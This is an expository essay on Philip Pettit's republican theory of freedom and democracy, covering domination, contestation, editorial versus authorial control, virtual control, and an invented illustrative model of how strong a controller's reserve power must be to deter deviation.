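# Contestability and Editorial Control: Whether the Power to Challenge Decisions Can Replace the Power to Make Them

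## Republican freedom and what it means to control a government

In political philosophy, republicanism is a family of theories that define freedom as living outside the uncontrolled power of anyone else. The name comes from the Roman Republic and has no link to any modern party. Writers such as Cicero defended Rome's mixed form of government, and Machiavelli, the English republicans of the seventeenth century and many of the American founders took up their ideas. In recent decades the historian Quentin Skinner and the philosopher Philip Pettit have developed these ideas into a contemporary theory. Pettit's version includes an account of democracy, which holds that a people can control a government whose decisions it does not write, so long as its members can challenge those decisions and get them changed. He holds that they need not use this power often to have it. Contestation is the act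 of challenging a decision, while contestability is the standing condition in which someone can bring a challenge and the challenge can change the decision.

All of this depends on a particular view of what makes a person unfree.

### The kindly master

Republican writers often begin with a slave whose master is kind. The law lets the master treat the slave however he likes, but he leaves the slave alone. Is the slave free? Isaiah Berlin, whose lecture "Two Concepts of Liberty" set the terms for most later argument, described "negative" liberty as the absence of interference by other people. By that measure the slave has a good deal of freedom, and certainly more than the slave of a brutal master. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* entry adds that the slave might learn to read his master's moods and stay on his good side, and so suffer less interference every year.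 By Berlin's measure, he would grow freer as he got better at managing his master.

Many people find it hard to accept that a "lucky slave", whose master never interferes, is free, and Pettit builds on that reaction. Goldwater (2020), in *Freedom and Actual Interference*, describes Pettit's strategy as arguing that slavery is a paradigm of unfreedom, so a theory that counts the lucky slave as free fails on the clearest case. Pettit calls the lucky slave's condition domination. One agent dominates another by holding a power to interfere in the other's choices that the other does not control, even if the agent never uses it. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, returns to Pettit's three-part definition of 1996, in which the dominator has the capacity to interfere, with impunity and at will, in choices that the other person is in a position to make.

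Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, counts as interference force, penalties that make an option worse, and deception or manipulation that hides what an option really is. He explains how his view differs from Berlin's by extending Berlin's image of a free choice as a set of open doors. Berlin insisted that all the doors be open, including those a person has no wish to use, since otherwise a prisoner could free himself by learning to enjoy prison. Pettit agrees, but imagines that beside the open doors is a doorkeeper who can shut any of them at his own discretion, so whoever walks through does so with his permission. An employer who may fire at will is in that position toward a worker, as is a husband toward his wife wherever law or custom gives him powers that she lacks. This is true even if the employer or husband is pleasant, or wishes he did not have the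 power.

An old objection to republican freedom is that it is only a roundabout way of talking about risk. William Paley raised it in 1785, and Ian Carter, Matthew Kramer and others have pressed versions of it since. On this view, having a master is bad only because he might interfere, and a kind master is less likely to. Suppose two masters each have a one-in-a-hundred chance of striking their slave this year. One holds back because he is good-natured, the other because a magistrate would fine him. The expected interference is the same, so the two cases don't differ under a theory concerned only with interference. Republicans think they do differ, because the magistrate takes away some of the master's power over the slave and good nature does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes this as the difference between making the master a better person and making him less of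 a master.

The reply does show that the two ideas are distinct. It is less clear that the difference is one of *freedom*, since a critic can agree that the slave with the magistrate is better placed but say that he has gained status or security instead. The label matters less for judging institutions. Pettit (2019), in *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, grants in a footnote that his case about the state would hold even for someone who thought non-domination worth having but declined to call it "freedom". His case does require the claim that a good record is not all that matters, because an authority may have decided every case well so far and still hold a power over people that they do nothing to control.

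People could also want more than non-domination, because it is compatible with a great deal of interference. A community might regulate its members' lives down to the smallest detail, always under public rules and never on anyone's whim, and most people would hate to live there.

### Why the state's own power dominates

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in its discussion of domination that Roman republicans distinguished *dominium*, the domination of one private party by another, from *imperium*, domination by the state. Protection against *dominium* comes mostly from law, such as criminal law, employment protection, the right to divorce, and enough social security that nobody has to accept whatever terms a patron offers. Pettit judges whether people have enough protection by the "eyeball test", which they pass if they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear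 or deference. But any state strong enough to provide that protection is also strong enough to dominate its citizens.

The usual illustration is the eighteenth-century quarrel between Britain and its American colonies. Britain mostly governed the colonies lightly, and in 1766 Parliament repealed the Stamp Act after the colonists complained. At the same time, it passed the Declaratory Act, which claimed full power "of right" to make laws binding them. Joseph Priestley pointed out that the power by which the people of England could make the colonists pay one penny was also a power to make them pay their last. Richard Price applied the lesson of the kindly master to communities, holding that they, like individuals, are unfree under a master however well he treats them.

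The same reasoning disposes of the benevolent despot, whose laws may be excellent. His subjects enjoy their liberties for as long as he goes on wanting them to. Could a truly virtuous ruler do better, one whose goodwill did not depend on a passing mood or on hopes for a kind obituary? Pettit considers this and thinks not. Virtue makes good treatment more reliable, but a virtuous ruler can still be corrupted by office or have a weak moment, and when that happens nothing outside the ruler's own will protects anybody. (A ruler who *could not* go wrong would escape the argument, but Pettit regards that as a fantasy about human beings.)

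Constraining individual officials does not settle whether the state dominates people either. A judge who imposes a sentence she dislikes because the law requires it does not dominate the defendant, since she is not free to do otherwise without serious consequences. But Pettit treats the state as an agent in its own right, with purposes and judgements that its procedures produce. Some philosophers disagree and think the state is just other people. If Pettit is right, though, the state may dominate people, and they can have a complaint about its power, even when no single official dominates them.

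So the state has to interfere, and the problem is how it can do so without being a master. Pettit's model is an arrangement between friends. You travel abroad at weekends more than you can afford, so you give a friend your passport and tell him to return it only at a week's notice. On Friday you beg for it and he refuses. He has interfered with you but not dominated you, because he holds the power on your terms. Pettit thinks a state could hold its power in a similar way.

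Pettit admits that the analogy is imperfect. Nobody set up the state as you set up the arrangement with your friend. He answers that nobody imposed the state system either. It is left over from history, and no state can safely abandon it alone, so its mere existence is not one agent's domination of another. A particular state can still dominate people through the way it chooses its laws. A state also governs millions of people, so no one can dictate terms to it without dictating to everybody else, and each citizen can reasonably ask only for an equal share in setting the terms. Since citizens disagree, they will never unanimously adopt any set of terms.

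Consent does not offer a workable way to keep a government from dominating its citizens. If every citizen had a veto over every law, no law would pass. If people consented once, at the start, to whatever a majority or a monarch later decided, they would be like someone who sells himself into slavery, who has a master even if he entered the contract voluntarily. The freedom to leave seems more promising but is still a weak safeguard, because every piece of habitable land belongs to some state, no state has to let newcomers in, and the alternatives may be just as bad.

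Pettit argues that citizens must share equally in controlling what the state does. He measures success by the "tough-luck test". Every state makes decisions that some people hate, such as a zoning rule that cuts the value of their houses. If citizens have adequate control, the losers can put the result down to bad luck, much as they would a natural accident. If the state dominates them, they have reason to see a hostile or indifferent will behind the decision, and to resent it. This demanding test concerns how the state reached the decision, so losers may still think the decision was wrong even when the state passes.

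### Three ideas of control

In his 2008 essay *Three Conceptions of Democratic Control*, Pettit rejected one conception of what it means for a people to control its government as too weak and another as too strong, and defended one in between.

People can affect something without controlling it. Suppose that turning the dial on a faulty thermostat always changes the temperature of the room, but sometimes up and sometimes down, with no pattern. You influence the temperature, possibly a lot, but you don't control it. A summary of Pettit's theory at IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, gives the example of a man who is not a police officer standing in the road and waving his arms. Drivers brake and swerve, so he affects the traffic, but he cannot direct it unless they take his signals to mean something and to carry authority.

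People in politics are often in the position of the man in the road. A protest may frighten a minister into acting, but not in the way the protesters wanted. They lack control because they can't predict how the minister will respond. If a government reliably did the opposite of what petitions asked for, petitioners could learn to ask for the opposite of what they wanted and would soon control it.

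The strong idea is that the people control the state as a driver controls a car, by forming an intention and having it carried out. In the best-known version, from Jean-Jacques Rousseau, citizens meeting in assembly express a "general will" and the laws put it into effect. Pettit's main objection is that on any issue some people will not share the supposed common will and so will live under the will of others. Rousseau's answer was that in a well-run vote the losers discover that they were mistaken about the general will. It is hard to see why anyone in a minority should believe this, especially if the majority seems to have voted for its own advantage.

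There is also a purely logical difficulty, which Pettit calls the discursive dilemma. Suppose a town's three voters must decide whether to build a bridge and whether to raise taxes. Ann wants the bridge without a tax rise, Ben wants the bridge and a tax rise to pay for it, and Cara wants neither. The bridge passes two to one, with Ann and Ben in favour. Keeping taxes where they are also passes two to one, with Ann and Cara in favour. But a proposal to build the bridge and keep taxes where they are loses two to one, because only Ann wants both. Each voter's views are consistent, but the majority's decisions contradict each other, so a government could not follow all of them.

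This leaves a middle sense of popular control, in which the people influence government and push it in a direction they accept, without needing a collective mind to direct it. In his 2019 version, Pettit asks for a system of influence to which everyone has equal access and which imposes constraints that everyone is ready to accept. These constraints come out of ordinary political argument. People who disagree about medical insurance or the minimum wage still have to appeal to considerations that the other side recognises, such as fairness or efficiency, and over time these become standards that rule out many policies. Pettit gives the American rejection of "separate but equal" as an example of such a standard becoming sharper.

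As Pettit himself says, common standards are often vague about what they demand and how much weight each should get, so several quite different laws may satisfy them, and somebody will have to choose among them.

Pettit also uses a thought experiment to show that acceptable decisions are not enough. Imagine that a committee governs a country and always decides on grounds that all citizens regard as relevant. Pettit says that it still dominates them because nothing forces it to reason this way, just as nothing forces a kindly master to be kind. Control begins only when people outside the committee, on equal terms with one another, can make it hard for the committee to do anything else. They can do this through elections, independent auditors, and challenges in the courts, in the media and on the streets. Such challenges carry special weight in his account, which treats the people more as editors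 of public decisions than as authors of them.

### A ruler without a will

Pettit briefly considers whether a government could avoid the whole problem by having no will to impose. He imagines rule by a robot that wants nothing for itself and does all that the citizens might wish, but he rejects the idea for two reasons. First, he thinks no robot could keep the law up to date as culture, technology and people's own sense of their interests changed. Second, even if one could, people would need some way to decide how to install it and whether to keep it, or later generations would be living under the will of whoever switched it on. The first objection is a prediction about machines that looks much weaker now than it did in 2019, but the second does not depend on what machines can do.

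Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram are more hopeful in "Rule by Automation" (2022), which Hamilton discusses. They argue that algorithms cannot dominate people because they have no wills, and that automation removes the discretion of individual officials, whose moods and hunger can affect their decisions. But if a bank uses an algorithm to decide who gets a loan, they say, citizens must have equal influence over the people who run the bank, so that customers can challenge the results. Otherwise the algorithm may pass on the will of its makers. The bank example and Pettit's robot example therefore both lead to the requirement that someone outside the machine be able to object and have the objection count.

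Both examples involve a single system with identifiable people behind it. But AI may come to write a large share of collective decisions through many systems, each faithfully obeying its own user, without anyone having chosen the overall result. This possibility is central to what some researchers call gradual disempowerment. If it happens, is it enough that people can still challenge the results?

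## Authors and editors: Pettit's account of democratic control

Pettit developed his ideas about contestation for states that hold elections. He thought a state needed both elections and challenges, each for a different purpose. So before asking whether people could rely on challenges alone, it helps to know what he expected elections to contribute.

Pettit often compares the people to the staff of a newspaper. Authors write the articles, and editors send them back, change them or refuse to print them. In a democracy, he thinks, the people play both parts. They write the laws indirectly, by electing representatives, and edit them by challenging decisions that seem to serve somebody's private interest.

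### Two ways for a government to go wrong

In *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain*, Pettit (2002) contrasts two views of what democracy is for. On the more familiar view, a people uses democracy to impose its will, much as an adult runs her own life. Pettit prefers to see democracy as a way of making government act on public reasons, his name for the shared considerations that come out of political argument. For example, nobody could publicly defend a new airport by saying that it would make the minister's brother rich.

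A government can fail to follow public reasons by missing a policy they support, which Pettit calls a false negative, or by adopting one they don't support, which he calls a false positive. Elections mainly help prevent false negatives, because parties that compete for votes have an incentive to look for good ideas. They are much worse at preventing false positives. A majority can vote itself advantages at a minority's expense, and insiders with money or connections can bend policy in private, where voters won't notice. To catch these cases, Pettit wants anyone who suspects that a decision serves a special interest to be able to challenge it with some prospect of success.

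The roles of author and editor overlap somewhat. Voters can throw out a government over one bad law, and protesters can push a government into new policies. Pettit himself cites the historian Oliver MacDonagh, who studied how Victorian Britain came to regulate factories, emigrant ships and the treatment of children. MacDonagh found that reform came in cycles of scandal, public anger and government response, and he did not credit the election of reforming politicians. Here protesters seem to have acted as authors. Pettit accepts this overlap but thinks we can still tell which of the two is the editor. He notes that the roles also mix at newspapers, where an editor who negotiates over changes can become something like a co-author.

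### One body or many persons

In his 2006 article *Democracy, National and International*, Pettit set out the possible forms of democratic control in a two-by-two matrix. Control can be authorial or editorial, and the people who hold it can act as one body by voting, or separately, alone or in small groups.

| | Authorial control | Editorial control |
|---|---|---|
| **The people as one body** | Electing the representatives who make the laws | Voting to strike down a law that representatives have made |
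| **The people as many persons** | Empty | Individuals and groups contesting decisions |

The cell in which individuals separately write the laws is empty. A law binds everybody, so if each person had to be its author, either everyone would have a veto over it or one person would dictate to the rest. The top right cell has examples, such as the Italian referendum to repeal an existing law, but Pettit's account relies mostly on elections and individual contestation.

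A single person can edit a law, even though she can't write one, because a challenge does not settle the matter. Suppose a woman contests a planning decision that lets a factory open next to her house. She can make a tribunal examine whether public reasons support the decision, but she can't dictate the tribunal's answer. Her neighbours can start the same process, so she gains no power over them that they lack over her.

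Editors also influence articles they don't change. Authors leave out what they know the editor will reject, and an editor who could have stopped an article but let it through shares responsibility for it. Pettit calls the editor's influence over an article she lets through virtual control, and he thinks citizens have the same control over laws they could contest but don't.

### Why the people shouldn't write every law

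Pettit argued in 2002 that a people who made every decision by referendum would lose the ability to contest what they had decided. This was his answer to the question of why a country should keep elected representatives if they are only a stand-in for the people. The usual answer was that a whole country couldn't meet to vote, but he pointed out that electronic voting would soon make that answer obsolete.

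The argument relies on the discursive dilemma, which made the town's votes on its bridge contradict each other. Pettit illustrates it with a budget. Three voters, A, B and C, hold separate votes on whether to raise taxes, defence spending and other spending. A "no" on spending means a cut, and the government cannot borrow.

| | Raise taxes? | Raise defence spending? | Raise other spending? |
|---|---|---|---|
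| **A** | No | Yes | No |
| **B** | No | No | Yes |
| **C** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Majority** | No | Yes | Yes |

Each voter has a workable plan. A would pay for more defence by cutting other programmes, B would do the reverse, and C would raise taxes and spend more on both. But by majority vote they have chosen to spend more on both without raising more money, which none of them wanted and no government could do.

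Suppose someone wants to challenge this budget. She might ask the government how the spending fits with the tax decision, and nobody could tell her. A could defend A's plan, and B and C could defend theirs, but no one supports the combination that won. People can challenge a decision by argument only if somebody at least claims to have reasons for it. A government run by referendum would often have no such reasons to offer, and Pettit writes that it would be "as capricious as the wind and the weather".

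Christian List and Pettit proved a general version of the result in 2002. No voting procedure can guarantee consistent group judgements for every possible set of individual opinions if it gives nobody a dictator's power and treats every question even-handedly, so that the answer to one question never fixes the answer to another. To avoid contradictions, a group has to break one of these rules. It might let its earlier decisions control its later ones, ask some members to think again, or give one person the job of sorting out conflicts. A committee can do any of these, but Pettit thinks a whole people can't, because it is too large and loosely organised and its membership changes every day. Citizens could set up a special body to reconcile their votes, but that body would then be making many of the decisions.

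Legislatures also vote by majority, so they face the same danger, but Pettit argues that they have better ways of dealing with it. In the British system, one party usually controls the House of Commons, and voters will ridicule it if its laws contradict each other. The United States Congress has weaker party discipline, but the Supreme Court interprets its laws as though a single rational mind had written them. Congress has a reason to be careful, because careless laws leave the Court more room to decide what they mean. Pettit admits that neither arrangement guarantees rational government.

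The argument works best against a government that puts every question to a separate vote. It is weak against an occasional referendum, which Pettit allows so long as it doesn't undermine the representatives. The theorem also shows only that contradictions are possible, not how often they would happen. Voters could avoid the budget problem by choosing between complete budgets, since any winning budget would add up. But whoever drew up those budgets would have a good deal of authorial power.

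### What a challenge needs

Pettit thinks people can contest decisions by argument only under two conditions. First, the two sides must have shared reasons to appeal to, which he expects ordinary political debate to supply. Second, the government must be transparent, so that people know what it is doing and how it justifies its actions. One way to secure this is to require officials to record the reasons for their decisions.

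Suppose a city council refuses a woman a licence for her market stall. If it has to give reasons and writes that the street is too crowded, she can show that it licensed three new stalls on the same street last month. She can also argue that the real reason, protecting the shop of a councillor's friend, is one the council could not defend in public. But if the council gives no reasons, she has to guess what she is arguing against.

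In the 2002 draft Pettit listed a third condition, trust. People had to be confident that the forums were impartial and would uphold good challenges and reject bad ones. He cited the psychologist Tom Tyler, whose research suggested that people accept a ruling if they think the process was impartial, whether or not they like the result. It seems a pity that Pettit later dropped this condition, because people who expect to lose may never bring a challenge, even if the reasons are public and the forum is fair.

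Contestation comes in three forms. *Reactive* contestation happens when people respond directly to a decision. They may appeal to a court, a tribunal or an ombudsman (an official who investigates complaints against public bodies), write to newspapers, or march in the streets. The market trader's appeal is an example.

In *representative* contestation, someone else challenges decisions on people's behalf. An opposition party in parliament does this when it questions a minister about a contract that went to a donor. Campaign groups on the environment, public health or consumer rights do it too, and Pettit thinks they probably matter more in this role than elected politicians do. These groups help people who lack the time or money to fight alone, but nobody elects them, and their claim to speak for ordinary people depends on how much support they have.

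*Regulative* contestation consists of rules that block in advance the kinds of decision that people would be sure to challenge with good reason. For example, politicians who drew their own electoral districts would be tempted to favor their party. A country can let them do it and challenge the maps in court, or it can give the job to an independent commission. Pettit compares such rules to the guidelines that editors send authors to save themselves work later.

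It's not clear that this last form deserves the name. Nobody challenges anything when a commission draws a boundary. The citizens who approved the rule may be long dead, and it's not obvious that a rule gives living people control merely because it helps them. Pettit (2024) later answers, in *Democracy*, that citizens who can amend their constitution have some derived control over whatever it imposes. On this view, how much control they have depends on how hard the constitution is to amend.

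### The condominium

Pettit uses the model of a condominium to show how these parts fit together. People own their own flats and share the roof, the stairs and the lift. They can't all manage the building, so they elect a committee, which decides when to repair the roof and how much to charge each owner. The owners don't make these decisions, but an owner who thinks one is unfair can contest it by appealing to things all the owners accept as relevant, such as safety, cost and equal treatment.

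The owners would have problems if they had only one of their two powers. If they could elect the committee but not challenge it, a majority living upstairs could elect a committee that made the ground floor pay for the lift. If they could challenge the committee but not elect it, they could get an unfair charge cancelled. They would struggle, though, with a committee that was fair but never mended the roof, because a complaint about unfairness works best against something the committee has done, not something it has failed to do.

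One big difference between a condominium and a state is that people choose to buy a flat and can sell it if they can't stand the committee. Pettit himself doesn't think that the freedom to leave a state offers much protection. The model explains how people can control a body that makes decisions for them, but not why that body may rule people who never joined.

### What changed in 2012

In *On the People's Terms*, Pettit rebuilt the account around a definition of control, which he gives in the chapter *Democratic control* (Pettit 2012). He defines the people as controlling the state if they have an individualized, unconditioned and efficacious influence on it, and if that influence pushes the state in a direction they find acceptable, or at least one acceptable to everyone willing to live with others as equals.

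In *L'énigme démocratique*, published in a French-language journal the following year, Pettit (2013) explains why he started again. He observes that almost everyone thinks democracy means popular control and makes a government legitimate. But popular control, as people usually understand it, doesn't make a government legitimate, because a majority can use it to run everything for its own benefit, leaving the minority no reason to accept its rule. So he had to say which kind of control would give everybody a reason to accept the government's rule.

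Influence is *individualized* when each citizen has an equal share of it. Giving each person one vote can still leave some people with no influence. If a country splits along ethnic or religious lines, members of the smaller group may vote in every election for fifty years and never be on the winning side. IEET calls this the problem of "sticky minorities". Pettit's remedy is to let individuals contest decisions, because a good argument before an impartial tribunal can win even if most voters oppose it.

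*Unconditioned* influence doesn't depend on anybody's goodwill, including the government's. If a government listens to the public only because the prime minister is a decent person, the people are in the position of a slave with a kindly master. To secure unconditioned influence, Pettit relies on the citizens' character and their readiness to resist. This is less reassuring than relying on a court or a commission, since no constitution can make people willing to do that.

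Influence is *efficacious* when it is strong enough to shape what the state does. Pettit wants to protect the channels through which people exercise it from two threats, private lobbies and electoral pressure. Electoral pressure is a threat because politicians who want to win the next election have a motive to tamper with the arrangements that make elections fair, as in the case of district boundaries.

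Pettit uses the tough-luck test to judge whether influence is efficacious enough. The test sits a little awkwardly with his case against referendums, where he complained that government would be like the weather, because he now wants people to be able to take their losses as they would take bad weather. The two positions are compatible if the state, unlike the weather, has properly considered the loser's case. Pettit (2025) restates the test this way in *The what, the why and the how of democracy*, saying that the system must force every decision to register and balance rival claims, including those of the people who lost. The "luck" is in how a fair procedure happened to turn out, so a random or senseless decision would still fail the test.

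The newspaper comparison treated elections and contestation as two roles that the people played in turn. The 2012 account connects them more closely. Contestation helps elections count as popular control at all, because without it the permanent losers would have no effective share in that control.

### Elections among other things

Since then Pettit has made elections less central to his account. In *The State* (2023), a book about what states are and what they are for, he deliberately leaves open how much collective power citizens should have against the state as a matter of justice. In *Popular Sovereignty and Constitutional Democracy*, he argues against neo-populists, who want to concentrate authority in a single elected person or body that acts in the people's name. He thinks the idea of a sovereign people fits better with what he calls polycentric democracy, in which many bodies hold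 power and citizens have many ways to influence them.

In his 2024 and 2025 texts, both handouts for talks, Pettit starts from the definition of democracy common in political science, a system that selects its rulers through competitive elections. He says that people have used the word this way only since the mid-nineteenth century. The Greeks called Athens a democracy although it filled most offices by lot. Rome elected its officials, but its citizens also staffed the courts, appealed to officers called tribunes against abuse, and protested in the forum, often riotously. Pettit concludes that we should define democracy by its aim of giving ordinary people equal and adequate control over government, and treat elections as one means to that aim.

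In Sydney in 2024, Pettit sorted these means into three groups. Disciplinary devices, such as an independent judiciary or a second chamber, constrain government from within. Contestatory devices let citizens, or bodies acting for them, challenge decisions. Selectional devices determine who holds office. By August 2025, Pettit no longer counted disciplinary devices among the citizens' own instruments of control. He said that checks and balances make a government *controllable*, and that citizens control it by contesting decisions and selecting office-holders. The change is an improvement, because a court can restrain a minister without any citizen controlling either of them.

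Pettit still wants elections. In both handouts he describes them as the way to fill the legislature and the top of the executive, and in the 2025 one he says government should stick to policies that have been through an election. His main argument for them is surprisingly modest. Elections may not pick the best people, he says, but they commit everyone to the freedoms that contestation needs. Candidates can't compete unless people can speak, publish and organise, and citizens can then use the same freedoms to challenge whoever wins. He would rather appoint judges, election officials and statisticians, because having to win votes could tempt them to do their jobs badly. The appointments should follow open procedures, with a clear brief and outside checks.

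Pettit's designs for a state keep both elections and contestation. He has also asked how far his ideal can apply to international organisations, which have little or no electorate.

Roland Axtmann, a political scientist at Swansea University, thinks that elections and voters have already lost too much influence. In *Freedom and Political Form*, Axtmann (2019) points out that the republican tradition Pettit draws on was often openly hostile to democracy. Cicero distrusted the multitude, James Harrington wanted a "good aristocracy" to manage debate, and the Federalist Papers praised the exclusion of the people "in their collective capacity" from government. Axtmann argues that Pettit has inherited this attitude, and that in Pettit's theory the people are no longer an actor that could transform society. He also accuses Pettit of expecting a theory of democracy to approve of existing institutions.

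The second charge is weak, since Pettit wrote in 2012 that even the best democracies would need many amendments. The first is harder to answer. In Pettit's account, the people act as one body mainly on election day, and in 2025 he wanted constitutional change to need a supermajority that spans rival groups, so that no single group could take over the constitution. Many people would be entitled to stop a majority with ambitious plans. Pettit sees this as protection for everybody else, while Axtmann sees a familiar fear of the crowd and can fairly ask who controls the judges and commissioners doing the protecting.

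## Virtual control: power held in reserve

Most citizens contest nothing on most days. Pettit thinks they still control their government on those days, but this control would have to be virtual, like an editor's control over an article she could change but lets through. His theory relies heavily on virtual control, because without it the people would have editorial control only over the few decisions that somebody contested.

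Take an editor who changes nothing. She gives a columnist a free hand, reads every column before it goes to press, and for two years prints them all as they arrive. The columnist picks the subjects and forms the opinions. But if he sent her a libel, or an advertisement dressed up as an opinion, she would cut it. She has virtual control over the columns if five things are true:

1. Someone else does the acting, for reasons of their own.
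2. The controller has a standard that separates acceptable results from unacceptable ones.
3. She would notice a result that fell outside it.
4. Having noticed, she would be ready to step in.
5. If she stepped in, she could bring the result back within the standard.

Most of these conditions concern what *would* happen, so they can hold even if nothing happens for two years. But the editor has control only if all of them hold. She loses control of the columns if she stops reading them, if she dreads a row with the columnist too much to intervene, or if her publisher always overrules her.

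The standard can be loose. An editor who insists only that columns be honest and legal leaves almost everything to the writer. Her control also covers only some of his choices. She controls what appears under his name on Tuesday, but not what he tells his friends at dinner. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026) explains the domination of a person by starting from the domination they may suffer in particular choices, and an account of control should start there too.

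### The key to the cabinet

In another standard example, the person in control is the one who is refused. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, describes a drinker who wants to cut down. She gives a friend the key to her alcohol cabinet and makes him promise to return it no sooner than 24 hours after she asks. As in the example of the traveller's passport, the friend is acting on her terms when he refuses her on Friday evening.

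Even if she never asks for the key back and it sits in his drawer for a year, she still controls what he does with it, provided she would find out and could do something if he refused to return it.

Simpson then changes the friend's motive. The friend still returns the key after 24 hours, but now because she irritates him and he enjoys making her wait, or because he has decided that waiting is good for her. On Pettit's view, he now dominates her. As with the kindly master, goodwill is not enough to prevent domination, and neither is a sincere belief that it would be wrong to keep the key. Preventing it requires some check outside the friend's own will.

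The story as told doesn't quite show that the drinker has control. A promise binds her friend only as far as he cares about keeping it, so if nothing else gets the key back, she depends on his honour. She has control because of facts the story leaves out: the cabinet is hers, she can call a locksmith, and she can tell everyone they know that he broke his word.

### Luck, trust and influence

A subscriber who agrees with every column gets what he wants from the newspaper, just as the editor does, but the subscriber gets it by luck. The difference appears only if the columnist changes his mind. The editor can then change what the newspaper prints, while the subscriber can only cancel his subscription.

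A town might choose a citizens' jury by lot because a random sample of residents will probably decide as the whole town would. Nobody can vote the jurors out, so they have no incentive to please anybody. Pettit calls them "proxies", who indicate what the public thinks, as opposed to "deputies", who respond to it. He argues that the people still exercise control because they set the jury up this way. A post on a philosophy blog, *democracy setup and control* (2007), objects that choosing an agent who is likely to please you, and then having no further influence, is not control on Pettit's own analysis. The objection seems right. The town controls how the jurors are chosen but not what they decide, so a verdict it likes is still luck, even if the lottery made it likely. If the town could dismiss the jury or send back its verdict, that power, rather than the lottery, would give it virtual control.

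Trust is different again, because a person can trust someone she controls. The editor may be quite sure that her columnist is honest and still be able to stop him. She has only trust when his honesty is her only protection. But trust gives her a reason to stop checking, and she can end up relying on it alone without deciding to.

Someone can also hold influence in reserve without having control. In IEET's example, the man in the road could not direct the traffic any better if he stood on the pavement, ready to step out. Likewise, an editor has influence in reserve but no control if complaining would only make the next column worse in some unpredictable way.

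### The ball and the posts

Pettit first developed the idea of virtual control to solve a problem about economics. In *Rules, Equilibria and Virtual Control*, Hindriks (2021) traces it to Pettit's 1993 work and notes that Pettit later applied it to functional explanation in social science, to democracy, and to goods whose value depends on their being robust.

Economists explain a lot of ordinary behaviour by self-interest, although people seldom seem to think about their interests. They help a friend who asks, or return a phone call they know will be useless, because that is what one does. Pettit (2000), in *Rational choice, functional selection and empty black boxes*, suggests that self-interest is present virtually. Habit and culture steer most of what people do, but when a course of action threatens to seriously harm their interests, "alarm bells" ring and they start to calculate.

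He asks whether any signals would set off the bells and whether people would act on them. The same questions apply to editors and citizens. He thinks there are plenty of signals: the situation is unusual, it has hurt the person before, or other people in the same position are doing better. To argue that people would act on them, he relies on what he takes to be two thousand years of agreement that few people resist temptation for long.

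That left the puzzle of how something inactive can explain anything. Pettit imagines a ball rolling in a straight line between posts. Nothing knocks it off course, so it never touches them. The posts explain why the ball would have kept rolling straight if something had pushed it, though not why it started rolling straight or still does. Pettit calls this resilience. He reads the philosopher David Lewis's theory of conventions in the same way. Most people drive on the right out of habit, but they would think again if the habit stopped serving them, so the convention is more resilient than habit alone would make it.

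In the same way, the columnist's own ideas explain what he wrote last Tuesday, but the editor's power to intervene explains why his columns would have stayed honest and legal even if he had been bored, short of money, or friendly with a property developer.

The comparison with self-interest makes the case for virtual control in politics look stronger than it is, though. When someone is about to hurt themselves, the person who would be harmed also hears the alarm. If a minister overpays a donor for a contract, each taxpayer may lose a few pence and never find out. Citizens usually need something to raise the alarm, such as an auditor, a reporter or a rule that officials publish their reasons. Even then, the alarm reaches many separate people, which raises the question of whether they can be a controller at all.

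### Correction and anticipation

Hindriks doubts that self-interest stays as inactive as Pettit suggests. One of Pettit's examples is a golfer who wonders whether to leave her club when the fees go up, and then remembers that she makes useful business contacts there. Pettit thinks self-interest takes over at that moment. Hindriks replies that it was probably involved all along, since people commonly compare fees before they join. He also thinks Pettit is wrong to look for a single motive behind each action. Someone who decides not to cheat may be held back partly by guilt and partly by fear of what others will think, when neither would be enough alone.

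He criticizes Pettit's theory of motives, not his account of democracy, but the same thing happens at the newspaper. A columnist who knows that the editor reads everything may write every sentence with her in mind. The editor's power then affects each column, even if she never changes a word.

Virtual control therefore works in two ways. In correction, the agent does something unacceptable and the controller puts it right. In anticipation, the agent avoids doing it because he expects to be corrected. Correction requires the controller to have real power, whether or not the agent knows about it. Anticipation requires the agent to believe in that power, even if it no longer exists. A columnist who doesn't know that his editor has stopped reading his columns will go on being careful.

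Anticipation has big advantages. It takes no effort from the controller and affects decisions she would never have had time to check. Correction often comes late. A market trader who wins back her licence after eight months has still lost eight months of trade. But an agent who anticipates has to guess what the controller wants and may guess badly. A nervous columnist might, without the editor ever knowing, drop a true story that the editor would have been delighted to print.

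### How strong is a reserve?

It helps to put rough numbers on this. The model that follows is this reference's own illustration, not Pettit's, and its numbers are invented.

Let *n* be the chance that the controller notices an unacceptable act, *w* the chance that she is willing to act once she has noticed, and *s* the chance that she succeeds once she acts. The strength of her reserve is the chance that all three happen:

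*r* = *n* × *w* × *s*

If *n* is 0.9, *w* is 0.8 and *s* is 0.9, then *r* is 0.648, so she would correct only about 65 of every 100 unacceptable acts. If her willingness then falls to 0.3 and her chance of success to 0.5, *r* falls to 0.135 and she corrects about one in seven, even though she still has the right to object and notices as much as before.

Some agents know *r* and care only about what they can get. Such an agent gains *G* if it deviates from the standard and gets away with it, loses *L* if the controller corrects it, and neither gains nor loses if it complies. On average, deviating brings it (1 − *r*)*G* − *rL*. It complies only when that is below zero, which means *r* must exceed *G*/(*G* + *L*). If *G* is 1 and *L* is 3, the threshold is 0.25. The agent therefore complies when the reserve is 0.648, since deviating would lose it about 1.6 on average, but deviates when the reserve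 is 0.135, since it would gain about 0.46.

Deterrence therefore depends on the stakes as well as on the controller. If *G* rises to 10 and *L* stays at 3, the threshold rises to 0.77, and the stronger reserve is no longer enough to deter. Appeal rights that keep officials honest about market stalls may fail to do so for a defence contract.

The size of *L* matters even more. If correction merely cancels the decision and the agent loses nothing else, *L* is zero, the threshold is 1, and no reserve can exceed it. An official who loses nothing when a tribunal overturns a refusal has no reason to avoid refusing everyone and waiting to see who appeals. Correction still helps those who appeal, but the prospect of it does nothing for the rest.

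The model also covers the kindly master, an agent who would rather not deviate. Its *G* is negative, so it complies even if *r* is zero, and its behaviour looks exactly like that of a greedy agent facing a strong controller. The model doesn't reduce domination to the probability of bad treatment, because that probability depends on both *G* and *r*, and only *r* measures the controller's power.

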